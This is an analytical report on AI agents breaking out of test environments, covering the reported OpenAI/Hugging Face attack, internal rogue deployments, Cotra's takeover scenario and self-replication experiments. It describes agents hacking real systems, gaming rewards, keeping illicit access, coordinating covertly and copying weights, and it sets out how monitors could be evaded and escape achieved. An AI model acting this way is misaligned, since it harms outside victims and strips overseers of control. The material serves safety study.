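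The agents in AISI's case misused internet access that AISI had deliberately given them, which is a different route from escape in this report's table. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of two hacking exercises with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions online, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the programmer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

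More cases came to light in the autumn. Willison's list includes OpenAI agents that exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis, OpenAI agents that attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May, and Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Some cases went unreported for months, and Anthropic found its own only by searching old records, so the true number may be higher.

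### No reported attempt to get away

OpenAI's report lists in detail what the agents took, which did not include a model's own weights, and gives no sign that any agent tried to set up a copy of itself on outside computers. AISI says its agents did not try to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to evade oversight.

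The agents at OpenAI tried to keep the access they had gained. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model regained control of the package server using material that earlier agents had left there. Hugging Face said the software directing the attack moved itself between public services. In security work, this is called persistence, meaning that an intruder can return after losing its first way in. Persistence is different from an AI trying to keep itself running, and the evidence suggests these agents were not trying to do that. Agents that were about to finish their exercises arranged for information to reach the message board after their own runs had ended, so they expected to be shut down. When Hugging Face cut off the last of the agents, one decided to wait and another posted on the board that its credentials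 no longer worked.

The outside investigation stopped at 13 July, so it did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems six days later, when agents had access to far more sensitive material. Its agreed terms also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Bad set-up

Many security specialists blamed these incidents mainly on improper test setup. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the attack on Hugging Face "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that long-established security practices still decide how such attacks turn out. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) accepted that AI was making real advances in hacking but urged his colleagues to keep the episode in perspective, because the effects of such advances often differ from what people expect.

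A mistake at one testing company accounts for several of the cases. AISI left the internet open and did not watch the runs as they happened. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". OpenAI's staff had known about the message board for weeks. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

But an open connection only explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, not why it broke in. AISI's figures allow a comparison between models because they faced the same exercises under similar conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the choice of model made a difference.

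Bad set-up also explains the attack on Hugging Face less well than it explains the Meta incident. Irregular said the Meta incident had involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking, according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses to get past an existing barrier. A better-run company might have stopped the agents in June, but they would still have been trying to get out.

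### Cheating that got out of hand

OpenAI's explanation is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found several cases in which cheating had been rewarded. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on, and so did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems.

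The agents' behaviour in July fits this account well. Agents with harder exercises or more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. AISI also concluded that its agents were simply trying to complete the task. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But that can't fully explain the behaviour, because other agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to succeed legitimately.

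Anthropic's investigation shows how hard it is to tell recklessness from an honest mistake. In July the company said that its incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that judgement. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw the same computer output without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. The model's commitment to the exercise apparently distorted its reading of the evidence.

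Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

The measured rate of such behaviour depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, but that total includes every run in which the model might conceivably have got online. It is therefore a poor measure of what a model does once it is online and has an exercise it cannot solve. When Anthropic recreated that situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary use, because all these tests ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its standard product instructions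 and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym.

Cheating to raise its own score does not explain why an agent in the Hugging Face attack wrecked its own exercise to help the others. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work in teams, using a tool made for that purpose, and that the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached it by looking back through its records, and the outside investigators did not examine it.

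### The takeover reading

Some commentators thought the response to the attack was too calm. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The agents acquired credentials, recruited one another, divided up the work and kept going for days without human direction, all of which an AI seeking power would need to do.

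However, nothing in the published evidence suggests that these agents wanted power. Everything they did served to pass a test. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell partly because the break-in had produced nothing useful about the scoring. The agent that had directed much of the earlier work seemed to stop pursuing the site once others reported no link between Hugging Face and the ExploitGym machines, although its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Agents making an early takeover attempt would have been more likely to continue, since access to a major AI platform has many uses besides cheating.

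Of the three readings, cheating that got out of hand fits the evidence best, and bad set-up explains why the agents had the opportunity. This is only mildly reassuring, because a break-in does the same damage whether the intruder wants power or a test score, and Hugging Face could not tell from the attack who was behind it. The incident also removed one reason for doubting that AI systems could ever attempt a takeover, namely that large numbers of them would be unable to coordinate. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more such incidents, because nothing guarantees that future models will be unable to find similar weaknesses.

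### Whether a sandbox can be enough

OpenAI's sandboxes failed at a connection the agents needed for their work. The agents got software packages from a shared server, and they used that server both to escape and to communicate with each other. Lampson had dismissed total isolation as impractical because programs need connections like this one.

The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks the problem extends well beyond test environments. In a passage that Willison quotes, he compares what happened at OpenAI to a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself between computers. A worm made of AI agents would need a message that changes what an agent does and an agent that passes the message on. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions that worked. Green worries that personal AI agents already share many channels for such messages, including email, workplace chat and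 shared documents. Sandboxing each agent would not help, because reading and sending messages is part of its job.

AISI's runs provide some support for this. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and followed them. But the agents at both OpenAI and AISI were working on the same or closely related exercises, and many were copies of the same model. A note from another agent was likely to be relevant, and OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate. Personal agents that work for different people on unrelated tasks have less reason to trust one another's messages, so Green's worm remains a prediction.

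## Unauthorised running inside the developer's own computers

The worm that Green describes would spread between the computers of different people and companies. An AI might gain more by staying where it is, because its developer's data centre already holds its weights, the hardware to run them and the systems that will train its successors. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks people underrate internal rogue deployments like this. He suspects they may be a bigger problem than external ones, mainly because he is optimistic that simple precautions can stop anyone copying the weights out.

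### Few actions to start, many to finish

Shlegeris sorts AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. He defines a catastrophe as a final outcome that the developer does not want to happen even once, such as an AI starting a war or amassing power on a global scale. An AI's escape from its data centre does not count, because the real damage has yet to happen. In a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, all the safety measures stay in force, but nobody spots or prevents the danger in time. In a catastrophe with a rogue deployment, the safety measures need to fail only long enough for a copy of the AI to start running without them.

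Shlegeris argues that causing a catastrophe takes a great deal of work. Anyone who wants global power, whether through wealth, weapons or mass influence, has to do things that people find very difficult. An AI could gain that power in a few actions only if those actions were wildly superhuman. He expects that the first AIs able to transform society will not be that far ahead of people, so they would need a large number of more ordinary actions, each of which gives the developer another chance to catch them.

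Starting a rogue deployment is much simpler. Shlegeris thinks that if an AI is doing research on a machine that holds the AI's weights, about twenty lines of simple code might be enough to start an unmonitored copy that has a serious chance of leading to catastrophe. That copy could take the many suspicious actions that the original could not risk.

An employee might also run the model for personal gain, or skip the safety steps out of laziness. Senior managers might use it against rivals inside or outside the company. Hackers who broke in but could not steal the weights could run the model on the developer's computers and use it remotely, which would give them most of the benefits of a stolen copy. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also warns that AI agents could create malicious software that infiltrates the developer's systems, and that dangerous capabilities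 could then grow out of control on the developer's own servers.

### The chance of getting caught

The more harmful actions an AI takes, the more likely a monitor is to catch at least one. Suppose the monitor has a 0.1% chance of catching each action, independently of the others. It misses any one action with probability 0.999 and all of n actions with probability 0.999^n, so it catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

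| Number of actions | Chance that the monitor notices at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor has a 0.1% chance of noticing each action an AI takes, independently of the others. An AI that needs 10,000 actions would go unnoticed in about one in 22,000 attempts, while an AI that needs 20 would go unnoticed in 49 out of 50. To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of the 20 actions, the monitor would need about a 14% chance of catching each one, roughly 140 times the assumed rate. The same pattern appears with any small chance of noticing each action.

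The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the monitor's chance of catching each action is independent of whether it missed the others. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the monitor has a blind spot covering everything the AI plans to do. The chance of noticing becomes 0.9 × (1 − 0.999^n), which never exceeds 90% however many actions the AI takes. An AI that needs 10,000 actions would then go unnoticed in about one in ten attempts. The developer might not discover this by testing the monitor on single actions, because the average catch rate would fall only from 0.1% to 0.09%.

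Shlegeris's examples of catastrophes without a rogue deployment mostly involve blind spots of this kind. An AI or a user might find an input that makes the monitor approve everything, or models might reason in a code that neither people nor monitors recognise. Harm might also come from many answers that each look acceptable. For example, an AI that writes intelligence analyses could introduce small, carefully chosen errors that together lead a government into a foolish war.

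A rogue deployment creates a blind spot too, because it is meant to avoid the monitor. If an AI takes 20 actions under monitoring and the other 9,980 in an unmonitored copy, the chance of noticing stays at 2%. The developer can raise this chance a lot with a separate check, such as an audit of what its processors are running. Even if the audit had only a 0.01% chance of catching each hidden action, a tenth of the monitor's rate, the overall chance of noticing would rise to about 64%.

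Some of the other simplifications make the developer's position look worse than it is. Launching a copy of a very large model is unusual, so a developer can watch for it specifically. An AI that does not know its surroundings may have to explore them first, which adds to the 20 actions. Shlegeris also says that the danger depends on what kind of access AIs need for their work. An AI that can only send requests to a model, with no access to its weights, has no such easy way to launch a copy. However, a developer may notice something and still not stop it. In June 2026 an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, and the run continued.

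Shlegeris names two ways his whole picture could be wrong. First, an AI might be able to cause a catastrophe in a few actions. He knows of no compelling case for this, and the best candidate he has heard is that an AI could sabotage its successor by tampering with the training data. Second, the developer might be unable to use the many chances it gets. For example, a company that has promised its customers strict privacy may not be allowed to look for someone who is patiently testing its defences.

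### Staying inside compared with getting out

A copy that stays inside the company has an advantage in computing power over one outside, which has to find or pay for its own hardware. The inside copy might use a little of the 100 hours of processor time that the company had authorised for a training run, or take over most of a data centre without anyone realising. Shlegeris thinks that even ten processors for one hour, a tenth of that training run's budget, could be dangerous. In that hour, the copy could take thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a more permanent place to run.

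An internal copy may also be harder to detect at the start. A limit on how much data can leave the data centre might be enough to reveal an attempt to copy the weights out, but an internal deployment does not move them. It uses the same machines and weights as the company's legitimate work, which may include thousands of agents.

An internal deployment is clearly less dangerous than an external one in only one respect, which is that it is easier to shut down. The developer knows where its data centre is and can switch off the whole site, or destroy it if necessary. This is reliable but very expensive, because it stops all the company's other work there. Someone also has to know that there is a problem and be sure enough of it to give the order, so easier shutdown offers no protection while the deployment stays hidden.

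### What happens before the public sees a model

The risk is greater if a company's most capable models are the ones it uses itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are among a company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more inside the company than on the market. A leading company could use such a model to get further ahead, and would have less reason to reveal it to rivals.

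The report identifies several ways in which internal use differs from use by customers. The internal version of a system may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. Some people and some other AI systems have privileged access to it. The company also uses it for especially valuable work, above all AI research. Apollo Research's summary of the report adds that companies might start using internal systems before fully assessing them, and discover what they can do through everyday use. Apollo considers access by other AI systems the most worrying kind, because the systems could reinforce one another in loops outside human control.

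Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could go badly wrong. In the first, a company unknowingly uses scheming AIs, which covertly pursue goals of their own, to automate its research or even replace its safety researchers. The AIs gain access to more and more resources through their normal work, and nobody detects what they are doing. In the second, a company's AIs speed up its research so much that each generation rapidly produces a better one, and the company accumulates enormous power before anyone outside knows. This could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly, even if the AIs have no hidden goals.

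The evidence for all this was thin when they wrote in April 2025, and they acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way on whether companies were using internal systems with minimal scrutiny. This lack of information is part of their complaint, since outsiders cannot judge the risk of a system they have not seen. Developers can use a system internally for months before releasing it. In an interview after the Hugging Face attack, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the best publicly available model at the time had been in use inside its developer since February, about six months earlier.

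The attack gave outsiders a rare view of internal systems, but only by luck. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have disclosed its part only because Hugging Face had already gone public. An intrusion that stays within one company has no outside victim to report it. Wijk and colleagues did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so the public knows about it only from the company.

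Other organisations also have this problem. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies and their contractors should treat AI models as they treat staff who might betray them, because the models increasingly have access to classified information and secure networks. An AI developer is more exposed than most of these organisations because its AIs also help to build the next ones.

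### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who studied OpenAI's transcripts, described in August 2026 how a hidden deployment could end in the takeover of an AI company. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as saying that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also expected that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027.

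The 50% is her impression of how far the agents' behaviour had already gone, not the probability of a takeover. The six months apply only to the ability to start a hidden deployment. She thought agents might need another jump of similar size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness before they would try very hard to keep one going. She described the later steps in more detail in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*.

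#### A reason to start one

Cotra thinks agents could have a reason to launch copies of themselves even if they don't want power for its own sake. In July, each agent had a fixed budget for its exercise and thought about it constantly. Agents that could launch copies of themselves would escape this limit and could start a group whose only job was to help them cheat. Cotra thinks that if there had been an easy way to do this, one of the agents would probably have found it and told the others.

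Critics object that she reads too much into what the agents wrote. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, cites studies in which models produced plausible reasoning that had little to do with how they reached their answers. He thinks the more sinister passages probably echo science fiction from the training data. He blames companies that connect a language model to powerful tools and let it run unsupervised for long periods. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

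Cotra defends talking about a system's goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, as people do with animals and companies. This seems right for the July agents. They kept going once they had the answers, which is hard to explain without mentioning that they expected a check on their methods. Their commands are also on record, and that evidence does not depend on whether their written reasoning was honest.

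A related dispute concerns the word "rogue". A commentator named Buckley was wary of the term because the models had not developed an agenda of their own. Häggström disagrees in *Going rogue*. He accepts that the models had not replaced the objective they were given, but finds it deeply misleading to say that they did not go rogue. Shlegeris's definition avoids this dispute because it does not depend on what the AI is trying to do.

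The more serious objection, made by a reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog, is that extreme behaviour in one hacking test does not establish a goal that persists in other settings, or a durable drive for power. Cotra finds it very plausible that a group of agents set up to help others cheat would evolve towards keeping itself going. That change would give the group a lasting motive, but nobody has observed it happen.

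#### A foothold that nobody notices

The next step is to take a small part of the company's computing power. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents that no human launched and no monitor watches. The best evidence against this scenario comes from 19 July, when the agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems were so conspicuous that the company's security staff soon shut them down.

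Cotra thinks this clumsiness probably came from what the agents had read. The research paper on their test described an automated scorer, so they hardly thought about people. The same models regularly talk to people and evidently understand them well. She expects that if the paper had mentioned human reviewers, the agents would have made an equally ambitious effort to deceive them. This is hard to check because OpenAI has stopped all use of the main model involved.

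Agents may also have already done this. Patel argues that the public evidence is consistent with a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI at some point after 12 July. He doubts that it happened, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. This reason is weak if the deployment was quiet, but there is no positive evidence that it happened either. Cotra believes that the agents lacked permission to launch new copies during the days she studied, though they may have had it later.

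Her forecast depends on the company as much as on the AI, because the difficulty varies with the company's security. She admits that she lacks the expertise and inside knowledge to judge it fully. A large foothold would also use expensive hardware that other teams want, so someone might come looking for it even if the monitoring had failed.

#### Recruiting the next models

A hidden group of agents running on an old model would soon fall behind newer models. Cotra suggests the group could keep up by recruiting each new model as the company finished training it, which would happen every few weeks. The agents could contact the new model and explain how to join. With deeper access to the company's systems, they could tamper with the training data to make the next model loyal to them.

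Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shares her concern about cooperation. In *Import AI 471*, he describes the July agents' willingness to make sacrifices for one another as among the scariest parts of the attack, and worries that AIs are both better at coordinating than people and much faster. The agents of 19 July also built on notes left by an earlier model's agents, which is some evidence of cooperation between generations.

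However, those agents were all trying to pass the same kind of test, so the old notes were useful to them. A new model assigned to other work would have less to gain from joining, and might report the invitation. Patel suggests that the agents kept quiet partly because they were so alike, and that a model with an independent origin would be more likely to give the others away. Cotra doubts that openly available models could keep the leading ones in check, because the open models are much less capable. If the agents tampered with training data to make a new model loyal, they would not need its consent, but they would have to get the change past everyone who works on the data or tests the result.

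#### Keeping investigators in the dark

The group would then have to stay hidden while its activities grew. Cotra points out that her own investigation had no real protection against lies from the model that read most of the transcripts. A rogue group could tamper with the AIs that a company uses to read transcripts so that they leave out the most worrying findings. Staff might not be suspicious, because these AIs already make plenty of odd mistakes.

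The number of actions required should help the developer most at this step. Deceiving investigators for months, across several generations of models, would take far more than 20 actions. Cotra accepts that a longer period gives people more chances to notice. But if all the monitors and investigators run on the same compromised models, they may share a blind spot, and then the extra actions add very little to the chance of discovery.

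#### From the company to hard power

At the end of Cotra's account, the AI company hands more and more of its work to AI agents until the hidden group controls the company's operations and the development of future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend completely on those models, which would let the group seize power by force.

Patel finds the basic story very concerning but expects it to take longer. He thinks AI research may not become fully self-accelerating until the 2030s. Cotra is also unsure about the timing, but she doesn't think the speed decides the outcome, because a deployment that takes twice as long would not necessarily get caught. She is right only if the agents get better at hiding at least as fast as the company gets better at searching. If the chance of catching each action stayed the same, twice as many actions would make discovery considerably more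 likely.

The final step also requires governments to adopt the models for military work and become unable to manage without them. Until then, a group of agents that controls an AI company would still need electricity, buildings and staff, and a government could cut off the power to its data centres.

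## Copying itself out and surviving on other machines

Cutting the power to an AI company's data centres would not stop copies of its AI that were running on other people's computers in several countries. But those copies would have to find, pay for and keep their own hardware. Researchers use the term "autonomous replication" for an AI setting up and sustaining copies of itself without human help.

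An AI that tried this would have to get through several steps, and people can block each one in a different way.

| Step | What the AI needs | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Permission to read the files, or a public copy | Tight limits on who and what can read them |
| Move them | A connection that can carry a very large file | Caps and alarms on outgoing data |
| Find hardware | Processors with enough memory | Few computers are powerful enough |
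| Pay for it | An income, or other people's computers | Identity checks, fraud controls, better security |
| Avoid removal | Time before anyone notices or acts | Owners who wipe machines and close accounts |
| Adapt | The ability to fix whatever breaks, alone | Obstacles it has not met before |

### Getting the weights out

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, which is 1,000 gigabytes or 8,000 gigabits. A connection of one gigabit per second could move them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, moving them would take 100 days. Simple precautions like this make Shlegeris optimistic about preventing theft.

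A cap on outgoing data does less to protect a smaller model. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes. Under the same cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it could be copied out in about 12 days. A cap also limits how many answers a company can send its customers, because those answers leave from machines that hold the weights. At 3,000 characters per answer, 10 gigabytes is enough for about 3.3 million answers a day. A busier company would need a higher cap, which would also let the weights leave faster.

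None of this matters if the developer has published the weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.5-122B. An AI with an internet connection can then download them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if a catastrophically dangerous model were public and small enough to run on computers that nobody monitors, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible. If only a limited group had the weights, authorities might still be able to prevent them from spreading further.

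An agent could also leave the weights where they are, run its own software on a rented machine, and query the company's model as a paying customer. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) expect weight theft to matter less as this kind of access becomes more useful. But the company could stop such an agent by closing its account, so the agent would gain little independence.

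### Hardware and income

A model runs very slowly unless its weights fit in the memory of the processors running it. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of these processors, costing roughly $800 to $1,250 a day. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs only one older processor, for $24 to $48 a day. The most capable models are therefore the most expensive to keep running, though cheaper models are less likely to earn enough to cover their rent.

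A rogue copy might get paid in cryptocurrency, which it can hold without a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that an AI able to acquire it can in effect acquire resources in general. However, a company that rents out computers can still ask customers to identify themselves.

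A copy also has to earn this income before someone shuts it down. Suppose, again for illustration, that each copy earns $120 a day after paying for its own hardware, and that starting another copy costs $1,000. A copy can then fund a new one about every 8.3 days. If copies last less than that on average, each funds fewer than one successor and the population shrinks. For example, 100 copies with an average life of five days would fund about 60 successors, and those would fund 36, whereas 100 copies with an average life of 20 days would fund 240.

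This calculation favours the AI because it assumes that copies pool their money. Suppose instead that each copy has to save the $1,000 by itself, loses its savings when someone removes it, and is equally likely to be removed on any day. Copies must then last about 12 days on average to keep the population level. Defenders can also cut the income. At $60 a day, the break-even life in the original calculation doubles to 16.7 days.

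Copies that break into computers don't have to pay for them, so replicating mainly takes time. In Air and colleagues' experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They cite the security company Mandiant's finding that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Copies could therefore multiply many times before anyone noticed the first, provided they could find enough suitable machines. Air and colleagues think finding these machines is probably the main bottleneck, because only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have the right processors, and the AI would also have to be able to break into them.

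### From METR's first tests to RepliBench

METR turned this idea into tests early on. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) counted an AI as capable of autonomous replication and adaptation if it could, without help, make money, use it to obtain computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change its approach when a plan failed. They did not require it to steal its own weights, so that the measure would still be useful if a model's weights had already leaked.

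Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all easier than real replication. For most tasks the agents received the accounts they needed, and when a model refused, a person rewrote the refusal as agreement. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent was supposed to trick a student volunteer into revealing a university password, but it researched a different person with the same name. No agent copied its own weights. The closest task was to install GPT-J, a small public model, on a rented server. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the real world, but that the tests were not enough to rule this out for the next generation of models.

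In its 2024 rogue replication threat model, METR described what might happen if agents did acquire these skills. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Much of the danger in this scenario comes from the number of copies. Kinniment and colleagues had already asked what an AI might achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. They pointed out that even crude crimes such as blackmail could do significant harm at that scale, and that the copies might also train more advanced successors.

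AISI followed in 2025 with RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks covering four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the groups, where the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time and two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

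RepliBench made things easier for models by using tasks that AISI describes as simplified versions of the real actions. It also tested the skills separately, so no model had to copy its own weights out and then run from them on another machine. That matters because a model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four stages, independently, would get through all four only 13% of the time.

### Models that copied themselves

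In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process by telling two models to replicate themselves on the computer they were already using. They chose openly released models because a model that runs only on its developer's servers has no access to its own weights. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. The copies ran from the models' own weights, which never had to leave the machine in these trials. The team had earlier seen a model copy itself between two computers on a local network. In one failed trial, a model ended its own run by shutting down the server it was running on because of a suspected conflict.

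Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether 32 models could copy themselves to a separate virtual computer. Each model had to log in to that computer, transfer its own weights there and start a working copy, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The models had a lot of help. The instructions included the address and login details, and the second virtual computer was on the same physical server, with a processor set aside for the copy. However, some necessary software was missing, and the models had to work out what to install. Even a model with about 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in three trials out of ten.

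OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their stronger models could complete only a few of the steps in replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' agent software did not bring out the models' full abilities. They may be right, but the tasks also differed. The companies asked their models to install a small public model as a stand-in for themselves. They also published few details about the help each model received, which makes that help hard to compare.

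In both Fudan studies, the models had permission to use the computers they copied themselves to. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested agents without that permission. The agents had to break into a web server, take control of it and install a working copy of a model there. The prompt told them to do this and gave the server's address. Each server had one weakness that was easy to exploit, no defences and enough processing power to run the copy. The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models, which cannot access their own, installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

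| Model | Whose weights it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 (0%) |

These figures leave out the runs in which a model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a copy in only 7% of all its runs. Refusals are weak protection in an openly released model, however, because anyone with the weights can train them away. Progress was also very fast, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only nine months after Opus 4.

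Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the attempts it did not refuse, but it usually failed at some point in the copying that followed. Some agents, most often those running Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded the same model from Hugging Face instead of moving the weights, though nobody had suggested this.

A successful copy could also make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, a copy succeeded in the second round 9% of the time and in the third 6% of the time. At those rates, without retries, only about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three rounds.

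Ordinary computer worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the weaknesses those attacks use. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that instead uses an openly released language model to plan a different attack for each machine. They ran it 15 times in an isolated test network of 33 machines. After a week, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%.

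Most of these copies contained the agent software but not the model's weights. A machine too weak to run the model sent its requests to one that could, and in the main experiments the researchers hosted the model themselves to save hardware. In a separate test, the worm had to install the model as well, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues had given the worm special tools for copying itself, because the model made too many mistakes without them. Real networks are harder to get through than the test network, where every machine had a known kind of weakness and none ran security software. However, the worm made no attempt to hide, and its model was small enough to run on one processor.

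### Whether an AI would try

Most of the models that copied themselves in these experiments had been told to do so. Copying on instruction is enough if the worry is a criminal who deliberately releases a self-copying agent. An AI that escapes on its own initiative would also need a reason to try.

Some evidence suggests that models try to copy themselves under pressure. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when the service they managed was under strain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service. Air and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to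 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

However, the researchers had designed these situations to bring out such behaviour, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a better opportunity but made no known attempt to set up copies outside OpenAI. An agent with a long-running goal might still try to copy itself, since it can do more towards the goal if it keeps running.

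### Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario

The best-known story of an AI's escape is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. Sable can learn and remember much as a person does, and its many copies work as one mind. It finds a way to influence its later training, escapes the company's control and expands, and the story ends in human extinction.

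Yudkowsky and Soares use the story only to illustrate how such an escape might happen, so explaining how someone might have prevented a particular step does little damage to their argument. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (If Anyone Builds It), they explain that they deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable might then have become superintelligent without any of the intermediate steps.

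The argument behind the story resembles the case against boxing a superintelligence. An AI that understands computers, markets and people better than its guards do would need to find only one gap they had not anticipated. It could prepare quietly and act only when it expected to succeed. Once outside, each copy it made could earn money and look for more hardware. If people could not recover from the first escape, they would have no chance to learn from the failure.

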